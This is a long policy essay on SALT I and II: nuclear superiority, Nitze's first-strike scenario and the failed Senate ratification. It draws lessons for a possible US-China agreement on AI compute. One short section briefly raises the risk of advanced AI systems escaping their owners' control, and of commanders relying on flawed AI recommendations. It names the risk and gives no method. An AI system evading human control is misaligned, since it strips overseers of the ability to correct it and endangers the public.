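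Conservatives thought the answer to Kissinger's question was obvious. *Strategic Superiority*, an essay on the website of the activist Phyllis Schlafly, argues that a clear American lead from 1945 to 1968 had protected the country and its allies worldwide. Kissinger came close to agreeing about the past, writing in *The Detente Dilemma* (1982) that American strategy since 1945 had relied on nuclear superiority to offset Soviet conventional forces and their closeness to key areas. He thought that once that superiority was gone, the democracies had to build up their conventional forces or face political blackmail. He complained that liberals welcomed nuclear parity without accepting this consequence, while conservatives talked of regaining superiority until they saw the cost.

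The United States therefore accepted equality in one technology while it sought superiority in another. Brown kept essential equivalence as the nuclear goal while he and Perry developed precision weapons. A president who proposed compute parity would likewise have to tell the Senate what would replace the lost advantage. Better algorithms would be a poor replacement if, as Astral Codex Ten argues, they soon spread to China. More ships and munitions would be closer to Kissinger's answer, but they would take years to build, and the United States would be competing where China is strongest.

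### Does an extra chip keep its value?

Sufficiency made sense for nuclear weapons because their usefulness levels off. If 400 surviving warheads could destroy every important target in the Soviet Union, another 4,000 would add almost nothing. The American force would deter an attack just as well if the Soviet Union had twice as many warheads, as long as enough American ones survived a first strike.

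The value of compute does not level off in the same way. A country with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model, and each copy can write software, look for weaknesses in a network or study drone footage. Each further improvement from training takes more chips than the last, but larger training runs have so far kept producing better models. In many military uses, how much compute is enough also depends on how much the opponent has. A system that defends a network against an attacker with 10 units of compute may fail against an attacker with 100.

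The American lead may still be smaller than it looks. At seven to one, China is a little under three doublings behind. If its total doubled every nine months, as the computing power of chips sold each quarter has been doing, China would reach today's American level in about two years. The United States would have more compute by then, but China could also do any task that today's American compute can handle, and a larger American total would add little for those tasks. Perry noticed a similar limit in fighter aircraft, where extra speed and agility were no longer worth the added complexity, so he put the money into missiles and information instead.

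Nuclear weapons limit the value of an AI lead in another way. Brown did not believe that any technology would protect cities in a nuclear war, because the attacker's advantage was so large. If that is still true, China could destroy American cities however large the US compute lead was. AI that could locate Chinese missile submarines or disable their communications would change this, but no public evidence shows whether more compute would make such AI possible. Without it, a compute lead would matter most in a regional war, where the National Security Council expected nuclear stalemate to leave room for aggression.

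Sufficiency therefore applies only partly to AI. Essential equivalence applies better, but it may not help the case for parity. It compares the two sides' forces as a whole, and China leads in shipyards, factories and electricity. By Chhabra's figures, China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. An American negotiator could argue that the United States needs a compute lead of several to one to balance these advantages, and that equivalence therefore justifies unequal caps. China would presumably reply that the United States has more allies and far more nuclear warheads.

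### If the systems are unsafe

The argument for superiority assumes that a country can control the technology it leads in. If an AI system escaped its owner's control, the country in the lead might be the first to suffer. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over systems a thousand times more capable than people in every field. A smaller danger could arise much sooner. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and that its mistakes would kill people.

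MIRI and Kokotajlo conclude that the United States should give up some or all of its lead in exchange for a joint slowdown. Others argue from the same risk that it should keep its lead, because a country two years ahead could spend one year testing its systems and still be in front, while two equal rivals would each fear falling behind if they paused. This is a good argument for having a lead, but it works only if the leader is willing to slow down. Under Sullivan's rule the leader could not do so, because every month of extra testing would make its lead smaller than it might have been.

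The Trump administration has so far treated safety and competition as separate issues. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Bessent called it one of the trip's major achievements and said it had "nothing to do with competition".

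## Did SALT II concede superiority to the Soviet Union?

SALT II, the second set of agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, gave both superpowers equal totals of missile launchers and bombers, partly because senators had objected to unequal totals in an earlier agreement. Much of its opponents' case was about what the two sides had agreed to count.

### The unequal freeze of 1972

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both countries from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. It gave no totals for these launchers, but the Soviet Union already had about three for every two American ones, according to *The United States and SALT* (1979), a film of the period. The limits at sea were openly unequal, allowing the United States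 710 missile launchers on 44 submarines and the Soviet Union 950 on 62.

To reach those ceilings, the United States could add 54 launchers to the 656 it had at sea, and the Soviet Union could add 210 to the 740 it had at sea or under construction. Each addition had to replace an older launcher, so the overall Soviet lead stayed much the same. In November 1978 the Soviet Union had 2,348 missile launchers and the United States 1,710, according to data attached to SALT II in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

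The Nixon administration defended the freeze by pointing to American leads in areas it did not cover. A news report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) lists these as multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and technology in general. Officials could also argue that the Soviet Union would have built more without a freeze. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 within five years, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), briefing notes from the month of the signing. The United States could not have launched a new class before 1978. On that estimate, the freeze stopped a Soviet programme and required the United States to give up very little.

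The Soviets claimed that they were the ones at a disadvantage. Their negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, pointed out that America's NATO allies had missile submarines too and that American boats could use bases abroad. He said the higher Soviet ceiling "only partially compensates" for these advantages. The American delegation rejected the argument.

Senator Henry Jackson thought the administration was relying on a technological advantage that would not last. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, and he argued that technology could not "substitute for numbers" in a permanent treaty. He was right about the advantage. The Soviet Union began deploying land-based missiles with multiple warheads in 1974, and by 1979 it had 752 multiple-warhead missiles on land and at sea.

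Jackson offered an amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement, which he did not try to defeat. The amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet limits. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*, 1972), and the House accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4 (Voteview).

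Few members of Congress could vote for inferiority, but the amendment did not say how to measure it. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, collected Jackson's explanations in *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). On 3 August Jackson wanted the United States to have as many land-based and sea-based missiles as the Soviet Union. On 11 August he wanted equal launchers "taking into account of throw-weight". By 7 September he was also counting bombers. Krepon argues that the amendment gave Jackson a way to judge the next treaty.

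The dispute was also about what nuclear forces were for. William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, told Jackson's subcommittee that the United States had judged every proposed limit by a single standard, "assured destruction", which required only that American forces could still devastate the Soviet Union after being attacked. He saw no evidence that Soviet leaders shared this doctrine, and said they treated the balance of forces as an expression of political power (Senate Government Operations Committee, *International Negotiation*, 1973). If Van Cleave was right, a Soviet lead could matter even if it didn't affect America's ability to retaliate.

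### Equal aggregates

Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal totals at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty* (1979). Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It kept both limits at first but lowered the overall one to 2,250 from January 1981, and it added two tighter limits on multiple-warhead missiles. These missiles worried planners most because one missile could send each of its warheads to a different target.

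| What the treaty counted | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 | Limit for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | none of its own |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 | none of its own |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 | none of its own |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,400, then 2,250 |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 | 1,320 |
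| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles only | 1,046 | 752 | 1,200 |
| Those launchers on land | 550 | 608 | 820 |

To reach 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33. Each side could choose its own mix within the totals. The treaty also barred both from putting more warheads on existing types of missile than they had already tested, and allowed each only one new type of land-based missile. It would have run until the end of 1985.

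SALT II met the standard Jackson had used in September 1972, which included bombers, but not the one he had used in August, because the Soviet Union kept more missiles both on land and at sea. Krepon writes that Jackson found the treaty "woefully deficient".

### Heavy missiles and throw-weight

The Soviet Union had about 300 very large land-based missiles, and the newest type, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads. The United States had nothing comparable. In SALT II, both sides promised not to build more launchers for such missiles, so the Soviet Union could keep its 300 while the United States could have none.

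The limit of 820 land-based multiple-warhead missiles was also less equal than it looked. Paul Nitze, the treaty's most influential critic, pointed out that the United States could not deploy its next missile, the MX, before the treaty expired. The Pentagon had already ended production of the Minuteman III, so the United States would stay at 550 multiple-warhead missiles. It promised in the treaty to keep three warheads on each, for a total of 1,650. If the Soviet Union filled its quota with 300 SS-18s, which could carry ten warheads each, and 520 SS-19s, which could carry six, it would have about 6,100.

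The administration's best reply was that this counted only the missiles on land. The United States had chosen to put more of its warheads on submarines, which were much harder to find and destroy. In 1979 it had 496 multiple-warhead missiles at sea, while the Soviet Union had 144. The treaty also let each side choose its own mix of land and sea missiles, so the United States could make up at sea what it lacked on land. Under the limit of 1,200, it could have 650 such missiles on submarines, while the Soviet Union could have only 380 if it used its full 820 on land.

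Critics measured the Soviet advantage in land-based missiles by throw-weight, the weight of a missile's payload, which under the treaty included warheads, guidance equipment and any decoys for getting past defences. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or bigger ones. SALT II limited the throw-weight of any new missile type, but not a country's total.

In March 1977 Nitze told Carter that cutting launchers without cutting throw-weight would make nuclear war more likely. Equal cuts in missiles can make the defender easier to disarm if the attacker can put more warheads on each missile it keeps. If each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and the attacker's carry 5,000 warheads in total, the attacker can aim five at each silo. If a treaty then cuts both sides to 500 missiles but lets the attacker put ten warheads on each, the attacker still has 5,000 warheads and can aim ten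 at each silo.

SALT II partly addressed this problem by capping the number of warheads on each missile. Shortly before the signing, Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, asked Nitze whether the limit of ten on the SS-18 wasn't useful. Nitze replied that the Soviet Union probably wouldn't put that many on it before 1985 anyway, according to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*. But the cap could have helped Nitze's remedy for vulnerable missiles, which was to move them at random among many cheap shelters. An attacker would have to aim at every shelter, and without a cap it could add warheads to its existing missiles as fast as the United States built shelters.

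Paul Warnke, Carter's former chief negotiator, thought the critics were fixated on throw-weight. He told The New York Review of Books that they were neglecting the other forces that made deterrence "not only a fact but a perceptible fact". Nitze answered, in effect, that those other forces could not stop the Soviet Union from destroying American missiles on the ground.

General Edward Rowny, who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, blamed the way the United States had bargained. He later told WGBH that Americans had hoped the Soviet Union might cut its heavy missiles if the United States built none, but that Soviet negotiators simply "pocketed" such restraint. Carter's officials told senators that Moscow had turned down deeper cuts and that they hoped to get them in SALT III, according to the 1979 news report *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates*.

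### The SS-19 and the Backfire

Critics had good reason to distrust definitions. The Interim Agreement had banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet Union would not agree on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation issued its own definition, which did not bind the Soviets. Two years later the Soviet Union began replacing one of its light missiles with the SS-19, which was over 60% larger by volume, according to *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a critical study by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. SALT II gave both sides a clear rule by defining a heavy missile as anything larger than the SS-19, but this allowed the missile that American negotiators had tried to prevent.

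The Backfire, a Soviet bomber, caused a similar dispute. Some Americans believed it could reach the United States, at least with refuelling in the air. The treaty did not count it. Instead, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that it was a medium-range aircraft, that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range, and that production would not rise. He confirmed a maximum of 30 a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union could have added nearly 200 Backfires before the treaty expired, more than the 156 Soviet heavy bombers the treaty counted.

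Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these promises and considered them essential. The treaty also left out American aircraft stationed within range of the Soviet Union, which Moscow had long wanted to limit. And even if the Backfire had counted, the United States had more heavy bombers and was about to arm some of them with cruise missiles. A side with 1,200 multiple-warhead missiles could still have 120 bombers armed with cruise missiles. At the permitted maximum of 20 each, those bombers would carry 2,400 warheads, more than the entire American land-based missile force. But cruise missiles fly at about the speed of an airliner, so they could not destroy Soviet missiles in a surprise attack.

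### Nitze's scenario

Nitze used all these imbalances to support one argument about how a nuclear war might go. He had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements and had been deputy secretary of defence in the 1960s. He was a registered Democrat and had hoped for a post under Carter, but did not get one. His biography attributes part of his campaign against the treaty to spite, but he had been making the same argument since at least January 1976.

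The scenario begins with an attack on the Minuteman silos. When each missile carried one warhead, such an attack would have used up more missiles than it destroyed, because some warheads would have missed. Multiple warheads reversed this. Aiming two warheads at each of America's 1,054 silos would take 2,108 warheads, which 211 SS-18s could carry. In a December 1978 speech, Nitze predicted that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy 90% of American land-based missiles with a third of its own multiple-warhead ones.

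His 90% figure depended on the warheads' accuracy and reliability, and no one could measure the odds of destroying a silo without trying the attack. If two warheads arrived at each silo and their chances were independent, each would need about a 68% chance of destroying it to reach 90%. If each had a 50% chance, a quarter of the silos would survive, leaving the United States with about 260 land-based missiles instead of 105.

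In September 1979 Nitze sent fuller estimates to Senator Frank Church, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. He estimated that a Soviet first strike would also destroy 35% of American submarine missiles, presumably those in port, and half the bombers. The strike would use about 35% of the Soviet Union's land-based warheads and less than 20% of its submarine missiles. His percentages, applied to the numbers declared that June, give the following result.

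| Forces | United States before | United States after | Soviet Union before | Soviet Union after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 1,054 | about 105 | 1,398 | about 65% of the warheads |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | about 425 | 950 | more than 760 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | about 285 | 156 | 156 |

The president would then have to decide what to do with the surviving forces. Submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos reliably, but they could destroy cities. Nitze believed the Soviet Union would have evacuated or sheltered its people by then, and in 1976 he cited calculations that American retaliation in the mid-1980s might kill only 4.5% of them. The Soviet Union could answer by destroying American cities, which it had so far spared, so surrendering would save perhaps 100 million American lives.

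Nitze thought such an attack very unlikely. He worried mainly about how the possibility would affect smaller crises. He believed the Soviet Union had withdrawn its missiles from Cuba in 1962 because of American nuclear superiority. If both governments knew that the Soviet Union would come out ahead in a nuclear exchange, he expected the United States to back down next time, perhaps over the Middle East.

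Carter's advisers accepted part of this argument. Vance said in December 1978 that SALT II would not reverse the growing vulnerability of land-based missiles. McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's former national security adviser, called the problem "unpleasantly real" in a letter to the White House but found Nitze's scenarios "highly implausible".

The surviving submarines are the main reason to agree with Bundy. About three-quarters of American submarine missiles had multiple warheads. If 425 missiles survived in the same proportion, and each multiple-warhead missile carried seven warheads (half the number tested on the Poseidon), the president would still have more than 2,300 warheads. A Soviet leader would have to risk his country on the assumptions that none of them would be fired and that the United States would leave its missiles in their silos during the half hour or so the attack was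 on its way.

Nitze told Harold Brown that a war with 100 million Soviet and 70 million American casualties was distinctly different from one with the numbers reversed. Brown wrote to Carter that he disagreed, because catastrophes on that scale were hard to distinguish and the estimates were extremely uncertain anyway. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that fear of devastation made deterrence relatively easy. In his view, a side could turn a lead in surviving missiles into political gains only if both sides kept sparing cities throughout the war.

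Nitze's answer to Jervis was that Soviet leaders did not think about nuclear war as Americans did. He pointed to their civil defence planning, some of which he had seen on a visit in 1955. But preparing for a war is weak evidence of expecting to win it, and the scenario depended more on Nitze's judgement about Soviet thinking than on warhead counts.

Senators could not easily check the rest. When Nitze sent a copy of his letter to Senator Jacob Javits, a Republican, he noted that Rowny and Admiral Elmo Zumwalt had assured him the letter was consistent with calculations based on American war plans and on the Pentagon's model of the Soviet ones. Members of Congress were not allowed to see these documents, and Nitze had not seen the latest versions.

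### The Committee on the Present Danger

Nitze also worked through the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group of former national security officials that became a leading opponent of the treaty. Its members included Eugene Rostow, a former under secretary of state, and Ronald Reagan, who described its warnings in his radio broadcasts. In 1977 he told listeners of a Soviet "drive for dominance" based on an unprecedented military build-up. Carter invited Nitze, Rostow and others to the White House that August, and wrote in his diary that they had insinuated that the country was "inferior to the Soviets" and that he and his predecessor had betrayed it.

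Nitze also feared that ratifying the treaty would make Americans feel safe, so that Congress would not pay for new weapons. But Carter's team expected the treaty to make Congress more willing to pay for them. Brown said in April 1979 that the United States could still build cruise missiles, Trident submarine missiles and the MX as planned.

The record of the first agreement supported Nitze's argument. In 1972 Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told senators that American security under the freeze depended on the Trident, the B-1 bomber and a defence for missile sites. The Heritage Foundation noted that, of these, only the Trident was still viable by 1977, the year Carter cancelled the B-1. The 1972 chairman of the Joint Chiefs said in the 1979 film that he had been "deeply concerned" about the imbalance in the first agreement but had supported it because Nixon promised to modernise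 American forces.

In 1979 the Joint Chiefs again wanted new weapons alongside an agreement. That August, Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* reported that Brown, Senator Sam Nunn and Henry Kissinger did too. They considered the treaty tolerable if the United States also built up its arms, whereas Nitze thought the treaty would prevent that buildup.

The administration argued that the United States would be worse off without the treaty. It could still maintain deterrence, but doing so "would be more costly and less certain", according to a speech from the spring of 1979 quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union could keep the 254 launchers and bombers that the treaty would require it to remove, and it could put more warheads on its largest missiles. In testimony published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT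 II Treaty* (1979), Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, told senators that the treaty "in no way weakens our security" and that rejecting it might make competition more dangerous. Toon often clashed with Soviet officials and had withheld his support until intelligence briefings convinced him that the United States could detect any serious cheating.

Some supporters of arms control were instead disappointed that the treaty limited very little, which in their view meant that the United States had also given up very little. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, called the treaty "something for nothing" for the United States, but complained that it restricted weapons only after they had stopped improving much (FAS's *Foreign Relations Committee Urged to Shrink SALT II* (1979)).

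### Who was right?

The critics were right that American silos were becoming vulnerable. *The Nitze Scenario* concludes that the SS-18 gave the Soviet Union a first-strike capability, but it describes the overall balance of the 1970s as, at best, essential equivalence. SALT II recorded an existing Soviet lead in land-based missiles, but it did not concede overall superiority, because it left the United States ahead in bombers and in multiple-warhead missiles at sea.

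Later evidence gives less support to Nitze's claims about Soviet behaviour. He thought the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 showed what a confident nuclear power would risk. His biography favours another explanation, that Brezhnev feared a pro-American government on his border and believed détente was already over. That suggests desperation more than confidence. The invasion ended any chance of an early Senate vote, but the United States still observed the treaty's limits until about the time the treaty would have expired. The Soviet Union never attempted the attack in Nitze's scenario. This does not prove his fears were groundless, because the new weapons the United States built in the 1980s, including the MX, may have deterred such an attack.

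### The same problem with chips

An AI agreement would give its opponents at least as many measures to choose from. If it allowed each country the same number of chips, Chinese officials could make Jackson's argument about throw-weight, that equal counts mean little when one side's units are much more powerful. If it equalised computing power, an American senator could point out that China's electricity supply is growing faster, which would let China expand its data centres sooner if the agreement collapsed.

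Definitions would cause trouble too. A treaty that limited "advanced" chips would encourage both countries to make chips just below the line and buy them in huge numbers, much as the Soviet Union enlarged its light missiles. Computers that Chinese companies rent abroad could pose the same problem as the Backfire bomber. They would not count toward China's national total, and an American president might have to rely on a promise about how China would use them.

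Algorithms are harder to limit than warheads. SALT II could cap the warheads on a missile because each side watched the other's flight tests, and both promised not to encrypt test data in ways that prevented verification. A better training method needs no test that the other side can observe. If Chinese engineers found a way to train the same model with half the compute, China's chips could train twice as many such models, and inspectors could count every chip without detecting the change. The advantage might not last, since methods spread between countries, but a senator could object to the agreement without proving that it would.

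Congress could easily pass a Jackson amendment for AI and ask that no treaty leave the United States with inferior capabilities. A freeze at the present compute ratio of about 7 to 1 would comply if senators counted chips or computing power, but it might not if they counted power stations. A president would therefore need to get influential senators to commit to a way of measuring capabilities before negotiations began. Jackson never had to choose one, so he could support equality in 1972 and still oppose SALT II, which adopted it.

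## Why did SALT II never come to a Senate vote?

Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in June 1979, and Senate committees examined it for the rest of the year. On 3 January 1980, days after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay the floor debate, which never took place. In counts reported before his request, supporters were well short of the 67 votes the treaty would have needed if all 100 senators had voted, but many senators were undecided. People who followed the treaty closely still disagreed years later about whether it could have passed.

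### Forty votes against the negotiator

The first test came in early 1977, when Carter, who had just taken over the unfinished negotiations, nominated Paul Warnke to lead the American delegation and run the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Warnke knew the subject well, but his opponents doubted that he would be tough enough with the Soviets. Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, a chapter written at RAND, blames the White House for hoping that a well-financed campaign against Warnke would fade. The Senate confirmed him as negotiator by 58 votes to 40. Some of the 40 might still have voted for a good treaty, but the opposition had gathered six more votes than the 34 needed to defeat one.

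Carter's officials then made a poor impression on senators whose votes they needed. In October 1977 Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, could not answer many detailed questions from Henry Jackson's arms control subcommittee. Sam Nunn, a crucial undecided vote, asked who was in charge of the talks. The next month John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and former astronaut, asked for a simple table showing how well the United States could verify each proposed limit. The administration took until June 1978 to send him one. The State Department official who delivered it presented it as the work of low-level experts, so Glenn had no assurance that the president or the head of the CIA agreed with it.

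Platt estimates that Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, might have brought eight to ten moderate Republicans with him in support of the treaty. But Carter campaigned for Baker's opponent in 1978, and in spring 1979 the administration turned down Baker's offer to mediate between the White House and sceptical senators. Better treatment might not have won Baker over, because he had already angered conservatives by voting for Carter's Panama Canal treaties and was about to run for president.

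### Cranston's count

During the talks, Time's *Coming Closer to SALT II* reported that about 40 senators generally favoured an agreement and at least 20 were firmly against one. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported that in the spring of 1979 Alan Cranston of California, the Democratic whip, counted 40 senators strongly in favour, 10 leaning in favour, 20 undecided, 10 likely to be opposed and 20 firmly opposed.

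If every senator leaning for or against the treaty had voted that way, supporters would have had 50 votes and needed 17 of the 20 undecided senators, while opponents would have had 30 and needed only four to block it. Glenn thought that as many as 35 senators were undecided. Cranston believed that Jackson could settle the matter by supporting the treaty, but Jackson had already made several speeches against it.

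Opponents could also kill the treaty by amending it. Baker and Jackson predicted in May that the Senate would do so, according to the news report *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II*. A simple majority could change the text, which would then have to go back to Moscow. Supporters therefore had to defeat each damaging amendment and still win a two-thirds vote on the treaty itself.

### What the undecided senators wanted

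The Foreign Relations Committee opened its hearings in July, with hundreds of spectators queuing outside the room. At the time, people expected the full Senate to take up the treaty by October, according to The Press' *S.A.L.T. push in Senate* (1979). The Armed Services Committee began its hearings two weeks later, and its members told Harold Brown, the defence secretary, that the treaty was unfair to the United States. They were harsher than the Foreign Relations Committee but raised few new points, according to Kaiser's *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel* (1979).

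Verification was a serious worry at first. The United States had just lost listening posts in Iran because of the revolution there. The posts had picked up the performance data that Soviet missiles radioed to the ground during tests near the Aral Sea, and American analysts used this data to check what new missiles could do. Glenn had told Carter that the loss troubled him, and he would vote against the treaty unless he was convinced that the United States could detect violations.

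This worry eased over the summer. *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reported that by late July senators as different as Joseph Biden, a Delaware Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, had decided that the treaty was verifiable. Goldwater still intended to vote against it. In October the White House (1979) said that a Senate Intelligence Committee report confirmed its view that the treaty was "adequately verifiable".

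Senators then turned to the defence budget. Nunn said he would support the treaty only if the budget grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation. Carter had promised America's NATO allies 3%, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs testified that inflation had already cut the increases to well below that. After five years, a budget growing at 5% a year would be about 10% larger than one growing at 3%. General Alexander Haig, who had just stepped down as NATO's commander, agreed with Nunn and wanted the Senate to hold ratification "in abeyance" until the administration corrected what he saw as serious flaws.

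Carter could give Nunn what he wanted without reopening the talks with Moscow, and he gave him a good deal of it. In May the Armed Services Committee had approved money for the MX, the new land-based missile, but barred the Pentagon from spending the money unless it reported on its plans for the missile by 1 October (NZPA-Reuter's *Senate panel backs Carter arms cash*). On 7 September Carter announced that the United States would deploy 200 of the missiles in Nevada and Utah. Each would carry ten warheads and move at random among about two dozen launch points. In December the committee received a preview of the military budget for the next five years, which Congress would normally have seen in late January.

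Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, endorsed the treaty on 25 October after Carter assured him in writing that the MX and new cruise missiles would go ahead. But Nunn still wanted more. *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979) notes that supporters had long expected Byrd's endorsement, and they still needed votes they had not expected.

Carter's promises also lost him support on the other side. The Federation of American Scientists, which favoured arms control, called the MX an "arms-control disaster" and blamed the treaty for the decision to build it. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, set out his doubts in *The SALT Process* (The New Yorker, 1979). By his figures, the Soviet Union would go from 5,000 warheads to 12,000 with the treaty and 13,000 without it. He thought that if the extra 1,000 mattered, the 7,000 that the treaty allowed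 surely mattered more. He complained that both countries were building new weapons and using the treaty to justify them.

Carter was trying to satisfy Nunn, who thought the country was not arming fast enough, and Moynihan, who thought the treaty did too little to stop the arming. Promises of new missiles could win votes from senators who agreed with Nunn, but only by making the treaty look worse to those who agreed with Moynihan. Arms control advocates got some encouragement on 1 November, when the Foreign Relations Committee unanimously accepted a declaration by George McGovern, a South Dakota Democrat, on the deeper cuts that a later treaty should make, according to FAS's *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979).

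### The two committees

Before its final vote, the Foreign Relations Committee considered amendments that would have forced new negotiations. Glenn proposed two in October. One would have required the Soviet Union not to interfere with American monitoring of missile test signals, and the other would have required advance notice of long-range missile tests inside Soviet territory. Some observers called them "godfather amendments", meaning offers too attractive for senators to refuse. The committee rejected both, the second by 10 votes to 5. Frank Church, the chairman, could rely on eight of the fifteen votes, just enough to defeat such amendments.

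On 9 November the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended the treaty by 9 votes to 6, so even the friendlier of the two committees was one vote short of two-thirds. The committee's report to the full Senate, *Salt II Treaty* (1979), is dated 19 November and includes the views of dissenting members.

The Armed Services Committee had no direct jurisdiction over arms control, but it had increasingly claimed a say in any treaty that affected American military strength, according to the National Archives' *The Senate Committee on Armed Services, 1947-1996*. Jackson was the committee's second most senior Democrat. Its witnesses included Paul Nitze, Edward Rowny and other leading critics, as well as Warnke and the officials who had negotiated the treaty.

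In late November, aides to senators opposed to the treaty leaked a hostile draft report and claimed that 11 of the committee's 17 members would sign it. One of the supposed signers, Robert Morgan of North Carolina, promptly said he would oppose it (The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979)). The committee then discussed the treaty in closed session for three days. On 20 December it adopted a report concluding that SALT II, "as it now stands, is not in the national security interests" of the country. The vote was 10 to 0 with 7 abstentions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The case for proceeding directly to SALT III*.

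The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of Activities During 1979* (1980) lists seven Republican members, so at least three of the ten votes for the report must have come from Democrats. The seven abstainers did not endorse the report, but they did not vote against it either. The report had no legal force, and the Foreign Relations Committee's recommendation still stood. But it helped the treaty's opponents politically, because a committee with a Democratic majority and responsibility for the armed forces had now rejected the main achievement of a Democratic president's arms control policy.

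### Cuba, Iran and Afghanistan

Soviet and Iranian actions had been delaying the treaty since the end of the summer. News of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba led to a closed Armed Services hearing on 10 September. Carter called the brigade unacceptable but later let it stay, which helped critics who said he gave way to Moscow. The dispute still threatened ratification a month later, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Troops row still a threat to S.A.L.T*.

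On 4 November Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The Soviet Union was not responsible, but the crisis used up time the treaty needed. The Senate was also busy with a tax on oil companies. By early December the treaty's supporters and opponents expected the floor debate to start no earlier than January, and a final vote seemed unlikely before the New Hampshire presidential primary in late February. Byrd had wanted to keep the treaty out of the primaries, and both sides agreed that delay favoured the opponents.

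Carter was still bargaining in mid-December. Nineteen senators, eight Democrats (including Nunn) and eleven Republicans, had written to him about the treaty. In his reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, Carter (1979) thanked them for welcoming his five-year defence programme, acknowledged their concerns about some of the treaty's terms and about growing Soviet strength, and offered to begin meetings soon. If Cranston's 50 supporters had all stayed in favour and none of the nineteen was among them, winning all nineteen would have given Carter 69 votes, two more than he needed.

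The invasion of Afghanistan began a week after he wrote. Within days, people in Washington widely agreed that the Senate would reject the treaty if it voted early in 1980. *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) reported that Senate Democratic leaders pressed Carter to ask for a delay before Republicans could claim that they had forced him to retreat. In a letter of 3 January, Carter asked Byrd to "delay consideration of the SALT II treaty on the Senate floor". He and Byrd both stressed at the time that the treaty stayed on the Senate's calendar, though later accounts often say that Carter withdrew it.

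Baker pointed out that Carter had now accepted "linkage", the idea that progress on arms control should depend on Soviet behaviour elsewhere. The administration had argued that the treaty deserved approval on its merits, although some of its officials had tied the talks to Soviet actions in Africa. Supporters of a compute agreement with China could also argue for it on its merits, but a blockade of Taiwan would probably end its chances just as quickly.

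### Was the treaty already lost?

Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger, which had campaigned against SALT II, argued in his 1981 doctoral dissertation that the Senate did not approve the treaty because it was fatally flawed, according to Platt's summary. An opinion piece in the Christian Science Monitor made a similar argument two days after Carter lost the 1980 election. It claimed that senators turned against the treaty as they came to understand its provisions, and that it lacked the votes before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

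Others blamed the Soviet Union. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, liked to say that the treaty lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", a region of Ethiopia where Soviet and Cuban forces had intervened in a war with Somalia. He thought that Soviet conduct in the Third World had turned Americans against a treaty that served their interests, and that the Senate would probably have approved it eight to twelve months earlier.

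Platt found both explanations incomplete and put much of the blame on Carter's political management. His evidence includes the Warnke fight and the neglect of Glenn and Baker. He also criticised the decision in late 1977 and early 1978 to present the treaty as a modest step towards a better one. Officials thought this was the safest way to sell it, but it drew attention to what the treaty lacked and gave liberal senators little reason to fight for it. The administration also lost time it could not spare by proposing much deeper cuts in March 1977, partly to please Jackson. The Soviets rejected them, and critics used them as a standard the final treaty could not meet.

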